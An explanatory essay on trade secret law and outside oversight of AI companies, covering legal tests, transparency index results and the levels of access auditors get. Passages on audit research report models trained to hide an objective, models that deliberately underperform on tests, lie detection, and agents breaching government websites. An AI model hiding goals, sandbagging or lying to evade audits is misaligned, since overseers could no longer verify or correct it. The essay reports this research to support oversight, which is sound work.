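# How Trade Secrets Limit Outside Oversight of AI Companies

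## What a trade secret is, and who asks to look inside an AI company

A trade secret is information that a business keeps to itself and that is worth money because rivals lack it. A recipe or a customer list can be one. AI companies claim trade secret protection for source code, training data, test methods and many other details of how they build their models and keep them safe, and they often cite it when outsiders ask for this information. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about how far such claims should stop a customer, a regulator or an independent tester from checking what a company says about its own safety. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the information would go to the public or only to an overseer with a duty to keep it secret.

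Suppose a company sells access to an AI model and runs software that monitors its use for signs of danger, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack. The company says a second person reviews every change to this software before it goes live. Three parties ask for proof: a hospital that may buy the service, a regulator, and an evaluator the company hired to examine its safety practices. The company tells all three that the monitoring software is a trade secret.

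That reply confuses an organisational safety measure with implementation details. The review rule is an organisational safety measure, meaning a rule, role or routine by which a company manages risk. The monitor's source code and the thresholds at which it raises an alarm are implementation details, the particulars of how engineers built a system or safeguard. But proof that the company follows the rule may include such details. A log of code changes would name the author and reviewer of each change, and would probably also show the changed code.

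### The legal test

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, a 1994 intellectual property treaty that binds World Trade Organization members, sets the international minimum for trade secret protection. In the WTO's published text, information qualifies if it is secret, if its commercial value comes from its secrecy, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats these conditions almost word for word, as Dubey (2026) notes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*. Congress wrote the American definition in 1996 and amended it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, differs, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret*, breaks it into the same elements.

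Information counts as secret unless people who normally handle that kind of information already know it or can easily get it. Dubey explains that a limited circle may know a secret, and that a combination of public parts can also be one. A monitor built entirely from published techniques could therefore qualify as a whole, as long as nobody outside the company knows which techniques the engineers chose and how they fit together.

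A trade secret's value must come from its secrecy. The U.S. Code once required that "the public" not generally know the information. Since 2016, the test has been whether it is generally known to another person who can obtain economic value from disclosing or using it. Potential value is enough. The preamble to the European Union's directive also defines value broadly, to include information whose unlawful leak would probably harm the holder's business interests, strategic position or ability to compete. It excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills that employees pick up at work.

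Reasonable steps to protect a secret usually include limited access, passwords and contracts. The standard contract is the non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient promises not to pass the information on and usually not to use it for any other purpose. Dubey calls the reasonable-steps requirement a duty of self-help and notes that national courts in Europe differ in how strictly they enforce it.

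The test supports only part of the company's reply about its monitoring software. The review rule is not secret, since the company has announced it. The alarm thresholds probably meet every element of the test, because a rival could copy them and the company presumably guards them. The review log is a harder case. If it shows that engineers skipped the review for one change in twenty, it is unclear whether that fact has commercial value because it is secret. A rival's sales team could use it, and the language about harm to business interests in the European directive's preamble gives the company an argument. But the preamble also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and the directive bars remedies against someone who reveals misconduct to protect the general public interest. A court might rule either way on a record that is merely embarrassing.

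The definition is still broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, computing resources, system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model) and even knowledge of what does not work. The mere fact that a developer is pursuing some capability could qualify if the developer treats it as secret and rivals would gain from knowing.

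### A right that nobody examines in advance

Trade secret protection exists as soon as the facts meet the definition. A company does not apply for it, no office examines or registers it, and it does not expire while the information stays secret. A company can therefore assert it the first time somebody asks a question.

This is convenient for honest holders, who would otherwise have to describe their secrets to an official to protect them. It also means that a trade secret claim is, at first, only the company's own legal opinion about its information. Hattingh observes that courts often confirm the status only when somebody litigates, and until then a firm has a strong incentive to treat doubtful material as if it qualified. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) finds that such claims have become easier to make and harder to dispute. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian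 Gauci writes that in Europe, merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct a regulator or delay enforcement. Gauci doesn't count how often this happens, so the claim is best read as a practitioner's warning about the incentives.

### How it differs from patents, copyright and confidential business information

Patents work in nearly the opposite way. Under the TRIPS rules, an inventor must have something new that involves an inventive step and describe it clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In return, the inventor can stop others from making, using or selling it for at least twenty years from the filing date. The public can read the description at once and use the invention freely once the patent expires.

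Unlike a patent holder, the holder of a trade secret publishes nothing and gets a weaker right. A rival may build the same monitor independently or work out its design by taking apart a lawfully acquired product, although in Europe a contract can forbid taking it apart. The law punishes bad conduct, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise to keep quiet. Kilic traces this to the treaty negotiations, where the United States failed to get trade secrets recognised as property and the drafters placed them under the rules against unfair competition instead. American law nonetheless treats them as intellectual property, while EU law does not grant an exclusive right to them.

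Copyright protects the way somebody has expressed an idea. The treaty's copyright articles, which appear in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement 3*, cover computer programs in source or object code but leave out ideas, procedures and methods of operation. Copyright might thus stop a rival from copying the monitor's code line by line, while leaving the rival free to write new code that uses the same method. (Whether anyone holds copyright in code that an AI model wrote is a separate question.)

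These gaps help explain why AI companies rely on secrecy. Patents require novelty and an inventive step, and copyright requires creativity, conditions that are often hard for AI systems to meet. Söderlund (2025) reviews the legal scholarship in *High-risk AI transparency?* and reports that trade secrecy is the protection AI firms choose most often, partly because its criteria are easier to satisfy.

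Confidential business information is a looser category. It covers commercial information that a company gives to an authority under a promise or duty of secrecy, whether or not it would qualify as a trade secret. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lists it with trade secrets and source code among the things that enforcers must protect. For example, the hospital's regulator might have to keep the company's list of its reviewers' working hours secret, even if no court would call that list a trade secret.

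### Who asks, and what each can compel

The outsiders differ in what they need to know, and they differ even more in what they can force a company to hand over.

A user, or anyone else affected by an automated decision, mostly wants to know about one event. If the monitor flags a patient's message and the company closes the account, the patient needs to know why and how to contest the decision. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Companies have long cited trade secrecy in response to such requests, but the EU's highest court held in 2025 that they cannot automatically refuse on that ground. Even read broadly, a right to an explanation of one decision would hardly cover a log of who reviewed which code change.

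The hospital wants to know whether it can rely on the service. It has no legal power to inspect anything, but it can withhold its money and make proof a condition of the contract. A large customer may get a lot of information this way, while a small one may get none. Insurers and investors are in much the same position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists them, along with users and policymakers, among the groups that need to know whether promised safeguards exist but currently see little of how the most capable systems work.

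Researchers, journalists and the wider public want to know whether a company's safety claims are true in general, and to compare one company with another. They usually have the least power to compel disclosure, but they can test the product. EU law allows people to learn a publicly available product's secrets by studying and testing it, at least if they are under no valid duty to refrain, and American law does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A researcher could learn a fair amount about how the monitor behaves by sending the model a few thousand suspicious requests, but no amount of testing would show whether a second engineer had approved a particular change.

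A regulator needs to know whether the company complies with the law, and it can compel whatever disclosure its statute allows. For example, the AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities require documents, technical specifications and data on compliance. Trade secret law leaves those powers in place. The European Union's trade secrets directive preserves any rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to authorities in the public interest, and it treats disclosures required by law as lawful.

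Courts can also order disclosure, and they have long-standing ways to protect secrets. In European trade secret lawsuits, a judge can restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Everyone else may get a version of the judgment with the secret passages removed.

Evaluators under contract are people whom a company hires or invites to test its models or examine its practices. They need the deepest access because others will rely on their conclusions, but they can compel the company to share only what the contract specifies. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In the monitoring case, the hired evaluator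 may see the whole review log or only a slide about it, depending on what the evaluator negotiated before starting.

### Public and confidential disclosure

Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, including rivals, while confidential disclosure gives it only to a named overseer who is bound to keep it secret. Gauci criticizes the AI Act for failing to distinguish the two, and argues that the usual fears about copying and competitive harm apply to public disclosure.

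In the monitoring case, if the company posted its full review log online, a competitor could study the monitor's design, and an attacker could look for thresholds to stay below. Those are good reasons not to publish the log, but weak reasons to withhold it from a regulator bound by a legal duty of secrecy or an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement. Neither sells a rival product or may pass the log on.

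Showing a trade secret to an evaluator in confidence does not destroy it either. Information stays protected when only a few people know it and they have a duty to keep it confidential, and a non-disclosure agreement is evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. If the evaluator leaks the secret, the company can sue. A person who learns a secret under a duty to keep it and discloses it without consent commits misappropriation under the U.S. Code, and a court can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary amount if the breach is wilful and malicious. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already rely on such protection when they routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has proposed the same arrangement for oversight under the name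 "qualified transparency", in which an expert body sees everything and owes the company secrecy.

A modest version of this exists for software controls. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines how a service organisation protects its systems and writes a detailed account for a restricted readership. According to the accounting firm KPMG, a SOC 3 report is short and can circulate more generally. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has itself undergone a SOC 2 examination. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs its tests, and the criteria include change management, the subject of the hospital's question. The auditor addressed the report to METR's management, users, business partners and suitably informed regulators, and wrote that nobody else should use it, though METR has since put it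 on its website.

The hospital could ask its supplier for a report of this kind without seeing the monitor's code, but it should check which type it receives. METR's report is a Type 1, which contains an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date, August 1, 2025. An equivalent report on the monitoring software could show that a sound review rule was in place on the report's date, but not that engineers went on to follow it.

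A company can still have honest objections to confidential disclosure. An evaluator may also work for a competitor or have weak security. A regulator may later have to release some of what it holds, because both the European directive and the American statute leave public-records laws in force. But these objections concern a particular recipient, and better terms can often meet them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an auditing team should read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

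## Which safety details companies withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have compiled since 2023, is the best measure of what AI companies tell the public. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which people build many products. The Index covers only public disclosure, so showing test records to a regulator in confidence does not raise a company's score.

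### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, worth one point each. Thirty-four questions concern the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average by nearly ten points.

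IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69.

That drop overstates how much companies stopped publishing. The researchers made many questions stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored below average. Without them, the average would be about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer, so a missing answer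 does not always mean that a company is keeping a secret.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (the number of calculations used to train its model) in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta, whose transparency score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects society. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may treat computing power as a competitive advantage. They also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, which would be a reason for secrecy other than protecting trade secrets.

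IBM earned all 34 points on resources. The researchers conclude from the wide spread of scores that openness is largely a company's own choice. That seems right, but IBM probably had less to lose from disclosure than the leading developers did. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

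Stanford's page for the Index still lists the December 2025 edition as the newest. The closest thing to an update is *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026), which covers only models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. It applied 24 of the Index's questions to 41 releases. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor, and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3 across successive releases.

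### What outsiders ask for and what they get

Outsiders ask about everything from organisational safety measures to implementation details. The table gives counts from Wan and colleagues for some of these items.

| Detail | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
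| Results of risk tests run before release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards in the model work | 3 |
| Organisation chart | 3 |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies disclose only some information about who decides whether to launch a model. A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a company would hold a model back or test it further. Developers usually state it in a frontier AI framework, a published document on how they assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. But a threshold does not identify who decides that a model has crossed it, or who can overrule that decision. Seven companies also described the stages of a release. In the passage Wan and colleagues quote, Google says it may test a model internally, then with trusted outsiders, then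 with a small share of users, but does not say who approves each step.

Safety staffing is harder to find out about. None of the Index's 100 questions covers how many people work on safety. The closest one asks for an organisation chart of the teams behind the model, which only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer supplied. How a company divides its computing power also shows its priorities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish this split regularly and that an independent auditor verify it, because a company could otherwise label its research in its own favour. In their illustrative example, 64% goes to research on making models more capable, 4% to other research, including safety, and 4% to the classifiers that screen for misuse.

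Companies publish test results more readily than what outsiders would need to repeat the tests. They have a commercial reason to show that a model is capable, but publishing bad news about its risks could expose them to lawsuits. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk test.

Even the leading developers differ in what they disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about their ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The paper lists five indicators. Each is reported by at least one of the companies, but no company reports all five. OpenAI even disclosed a notable decline in this ability for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic defines several of the measures differently, so readers cannot directly compare its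 figures with those of the other two.

Incident logs would record what went wrong and how the company responded. Wan and colleagues checked whether companies disclose major security incidents and cases of misuse, and scored this together with related matters, such as how outsiders can report flaws. OpenAI earned 71% of the points in that group, Anthropic 57% and Google 43%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. A full log would also include near misses and internal checks that staff skipped, but no question covered these.

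Internal use of unreleased models has become a concern because developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and build the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the public information about this use. Anthropic said its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, and reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity. OpenAI said its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Charnock and colleagues want to know more, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders also ask who or what wrote a piece of software. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires quarterly summaries of companies'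 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify which facts about that use a company must disclose.

Disclosing security controls helps people hold a company to account but can also give attackers useful information, a tension Brundage and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they met their promise to secure model weights. By the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 scored companies described their measures. Wan and colleagues believe that a description at this level reduces security little or not at all, and note that Anthropic and Google both provided one, although they cite security when withholding other details. Readers could learn from such a description that a company restricts access to the weights, for example, but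 could hardly judge whether the restriction would stop a skilled thief.

Five companies disclosed the size of their training datasets, but only IBM named the sources it had licensed, even though the press has reported many licensing deals. Ul Islam and Zaman found the same pattern in open-weight models, where 23 of 27 releases gave the size of the data but only two gave the mix of languages. Only two of all 41 releases met the standard for reporting training compute.

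Companies keep most implementation details private. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Still, companies differ in what they withhold. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and IBM each publish the default system prompt for at least one product, although Hattingh says a company could claim a system prompt as a trade secret.

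### Which details meet the legal definition

Some of these details easily pass the legal test of secrecy, value and reasonable steps, and others hardly pass it at all.

The weights of a closed model are the clearest example of a trade secret. Rivals lack them, would pay a great deal for them and could run the model almost immediately if they had them. A company that publishes its weights, as five of the 13 in the Index did, can no longer claim them as a trade secret. For the other companies, the most likely dispute is whether they took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and a court could hardly decide that without examining their security controls.

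A new test procedure probably qualifies as a trade secret too. Suppose a developer invents a better way to test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. A rival could save months by copying it. Secrecy also keeps the test useful. If the questions and answers leak into training data, later models may score well by memorizing them. But if the developer announced only that its model gave dangerous help in 12 of 100 trials, no rival could rebuild the test from that figure, so the developer would need some other argument for withholding the result.

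Knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret. Suppose engineers spend six months on a filter for dangerous requests and then find an easy way around it. That knowledge has commercial value because a rival that learned of the failure would avoid the same dead end. Keeping it secret can harm safety, since another developer may be about to release a product with the same faulty filter. But the definition of a trade secret does not depend on whether sharing the information would make other developers' products safer.

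Companies have a weak case for treating the number of their safety staff as a trade secret. Former employees and recruiters can often estimate it, and a rival would probably gain little from the exact figure. A breakdown by project is more sensitive, because a rival that saw twenty new specialists in one field could infer what the company plans to build.

The name of the person who can stop a launch has even less commercial value. A rival might try to hire that person, but it could do the same with any senior employee. The company may have good privacy and personal safety reasons to withhold the name from the public, such as a risk of harassment, but it could address them by publishing the role without the name.

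The hardest case is a check that a company promised but never carried out, like the skipped code reviews in the monitoring example. Suppose a company said it would repeat its safety tests before every major update, then skipped them once. Few people know, and managers have told them to keep quiet, so the company can point to both secrecy and precautions. The remaining requirement for a trade secret is that the information has economic value because it is secret. A rival cannot improve its own product by learning that another company skipped a test. It can only tell customers, who would then stop believing that the company had run the tests as promised.

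The company can reply that American law also counts the value of disclosing information. But if the company had run the tests on time, that fact would have been worth nothing to a rival, and the company would gladly have announced it. Hiding a skipped test spares the company embarrassment, and perhaps liability, much more than it protects its competitive position, so a court should be slow to protect that information as a trade secret. The records may still contain real secrets, such as the test questions, but the company can withhold those and admit that it skipped the test.

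Charnock and colleagues likewise separate intellectual property concerns from public relations concerns in discussing internal use. They argue that a high-level public summary can protect a company's methods but cannot remove the risk that a regulator who sees the details will dislike them, and that a company is better off learning of such a problem early.

### How secrecy distorted estimates of training compute

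Withholding even one number, such as training compute, can mislead people outside a company. The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and tries to estimate training compute when a developer does not report it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that one of Epoch's methods relies on details of the hardware and its use. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database had no training compute figure, and that many of those were the newest leading models.

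An outsider's estimate of training compute depends heavily on guesses. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who guesses that the company used 40,000 chips will estimate 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53.

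On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed roughly how much computation its models had used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have overestimated the role of large training runs and underestimated that of better algorithms.

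The error matters for regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN worried that the news undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might need less computing power than the agreements' designers assumed. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the company's statement covered only "most" models.

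McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. So the earlier silence probably protected a real trade secret. But Anthropic could have given the figures to a regulator in confidence. That would have corrected the estimates for the people setting thresholds without informing its rivals.

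## Whether overseers need the implementation details

A company that refuses to show a detail even to an overseer sworn to secrecy needs a stronger argument than one that merely declines to publish it. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The detail is valuable because rivals lack it.
2. Showing it to an overseer creates a risk that it will reach those rivals.
3. The overseer can judge safety without it.
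4. So the company may withhold it.

The case for withholding implementation details depends mostly on whether overseers can do their work without them. If they can, even a small risk of a leak is reason enough to withhold the details. Otherwise, someone has to weigh the harm of a leak against the harm of a missed danger, and the fact that the details are valuable does not settle which harm is greater.

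### What secrecy protects

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on experiments, most of which fail, before it finds a training method that fits on two pages. A rival that obtained those pages could build an equally good model without paying for the experiments, and could charge less for it. Developers who expected this would spend less on research. Economists call the rival's behaviour free-riding, and preventing it is the main justification for trade secrecy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and model architectures to keep a competitive advantage.

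Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept this reasoning but narrow it. In their view, secrecy benefits society only where disclosure would prevent an innovator from recovering its investment. Disclosure often would not prevent this, because the innovator also profits from being first to market, from network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it), or from patents and copyright. If a public body commissions a custom system, the contract price already covers the research.

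Trade secrecy may last too long. The law assumes that the time rivals need to take a product apart or invent the same thing themselves is roughly proportional to the original investment. But a company that runs its monitoring software on its own servers never sells a copy for rivals to take apart, so it may keep the secret long after it has recovered its costs.

Nobody knows how large these effects are. Economists have closely studied the trade-off behind patents, in which buyers pay a monopoly price for some years in return for an invention that might not otherwise exist. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that trade secret and confidentiality law lacks a comparably robust account, although a few scholars have offered one. There is therefore little research to support or rebut a company's claim that confidential inspection would damage innovation. The closest precedent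 is computer security, where companies have long made the same objection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) observes that growing openness does not appear to have crippled that industry. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it concerns public disclosure, which gives up more secrecy than showing something to a regulator.

### How a secret could leak through an overseer

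The hardest leaks to prevent are of information that inspectors remember. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An inspector might also take a job with a rival company. A non-disclosure agreement can forbid an inspector to pass on files, but it cannot make the inspector forget that a promising approach failed.

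Authorities have to release documents under public-records laws, and they can also suffer break-ins. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention a recent breach of Australian government websites by autonomous OpenAI agents. They also note that people have used ordinary query access to work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data and train competing models on its answers. These leaks through query access partly undermine the companies' case, since companies sell that access to the public and evidently accept some leakage when customers pay for it.

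Companies also accept the risk that staff will leave and take know-how to competitors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on such know-how, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. The paper gives no count of leaks by either group, and it concedes that a company may find it harder to enforce its security rules on outsiders than on employees. Still, a few auditors probably add little to the risk that companies already take with their own staff.

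Some precautions work well against copying. An evaluator can run tests through an interface that keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare on-site evaluation with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically. Leaks are also a concern in recent discussions of embedding evaluators inside AI companies.

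The remaining risk matters more for some details than for others. A developer could never get stolen weights back, but it could change a leaked alarm threshold the same day. A record of who reviewed which code change would be of little use to a rival if the developer had removed the code from it.

Developers who say they fear leaks may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits, which Casper and colleagues suggest as another reason developers resist deeper access. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that make or use automated decision systems as agents of the public whose interests can differ from the public's, and conclude that nobody should take these companies' secrecy claims at face value.

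### What an overseer can learn from queries alone

Researchers classify an overseer's access by what the overseer can see. The terms below follow Casper and colleagues, and the last column applies them to the monitoring software and its code-review rule.

| Kind of access | What the overseer gets | What it could show about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to its own queries | Which suspicious requests get a response |
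| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close a request came to the alarm threshold |
| White-box | The weights and all internal activity, with freedom to retrain the model | Weaknesses that ordinary queries rarely trigger |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Whether a second engineer reviewed each change |

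White-box access includes the two kinds above it, but outside-the-box access is separate, so an overseer could have all of a model's weights and still not know whether anyone followed the review rule.

The best support for relying on queries comes from other industries, where, for example, a regulator can crash-test a car without studying the factory. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, saying there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

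Hadfield and Koh think the comparison with other industries fails. Regulators of cars and medicines can test the product themselves and draw on public science. The largest AI models cost too much for governments or universities to reproduce, and developers train them in secret, so there is little public science about them. Hadfield and Koh conclude that evaluating these models requires access to the data and training procedures as well as the models' answers. They note that even in the pharmaceutical industry, inspectors may enter production facilities to check that manufacturers follow the rules.

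Casper and colleagues surveyed what black-box tests miss. A model can receive so many possible inputs that evaluators must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Queries can show that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. They also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, so if a request for help with a cyberattack fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

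That 2024 survey drew on existing research, and later experiments have tested its conclusion more directly. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, trained it not to reveal that objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only query the model. Because it lacked both the weights and the training data, the contest doesn't clearly show how much each mattered, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. *AuditBench* also cites a study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. This gap is serious because a model that hides a dangerous ability would pass a test for it.

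In the most systematic comparison, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each auditor could make, how large it was, and how much of the audited model's internals it could access. Access to the internals helped more for some questions than for others.

Access to the classifiers' internals did little to help auditors measure fairness. The auditors estimated how differently 1,650 simple classifiers treated two groups, measured as a gap between 0 and 1. For larger auditors, more queries cut the error in these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

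In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they saw more of the classifier's internals. An overseer that sees only final answers may be unable to tell whether they are genuine.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The researchers scored each auditor by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. Those with only 100 transcripts and a view of the layer nearest the output averaged 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and a view of that layer averaged 0.98. Seeing deeper layers added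 almost nothing. But when auditors with the fullest access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because a real overseer would rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

Companies can use these results to negotiate for less access. An auditor that needs only one layer's signals cannot justify asking for a copy of the weights, and for some questions a company could offer more queries or computing power instead of deeper access. However, two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the benefit of access varied a lot even among the four language models, so the figures do not support a fixed rule.

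NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, likewise says the degree of access should vary with the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest black-box access might suffice for a minor update to an existing model, and white-box access might suit a model whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the evaluation.

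In practice, access often depends on what a party owns rather than what it needs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), after an incident the developer can typically examine everything, a business that uses the model has its own logs, and an outside regulator can only query the model unless the developer cooperates. Brundage and colleagues also found that access to internals, source code and internal test results remained highly limited, although they expect rigorous assessment to increasingly require it.

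### What source code tells an inspector

Companies guard source code more instinctively than any other detail, but an inspector may learn little from it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) argues that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because programmers write the learning procedure, but the rule the system applies comes from the data. An inspector who read every line of a model's training code would still not know how the model responds to a question about pathogens.

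Faults can also go unnoticed in open code. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the widely used security software OpenSSL in 2011. Anyone could read the code, and hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on it, yet programmers did not find the flaw until 2014.

This is a good argument against routinely demanding source code, but a weaker one for refusing a specific request. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) cites research that found code audits most useful when the inspector has a clear question about how the software works and a fixed standard to judge it by. Much of an AI company's safety machinery is ordinary software that can be audited this way. An engineer can read a few lines of code to see whether the monitor sends every alarm to a human or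 drops alarms when the queue is full. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) also think disclosing source code and training data is warranted in a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, though often of little value elsewhere.

Access to the developer's code also saves evaluators time. Casper and colleagues explain that retraining a model to look for hidden abilities takes carefully configured software, which a developer may have spent months tuning. An evaluator who has to rebuild it may run a worse test.

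Kroll and colleagues want companies to design systems from the start so that an authority can verify that the announced rules were followed, rather than take the company's word, even while some details stay secret. They warn that logs alone do not prove that the program a company disclosed is the program it ran. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools cannot rule out discrimination either, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Technical tools cannot guarantee safety either, because even a flawless monitor does not help if the staff on duty dismiss its alarms.

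### Whether describing a safeguard helps attackers

Details of a safeguard could help attackers even if the safeguard had no commercial value. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues extend this concern to evaluators, who could learn about weaknesses in a developer's safety filters that would help an attacker if the information leaked.

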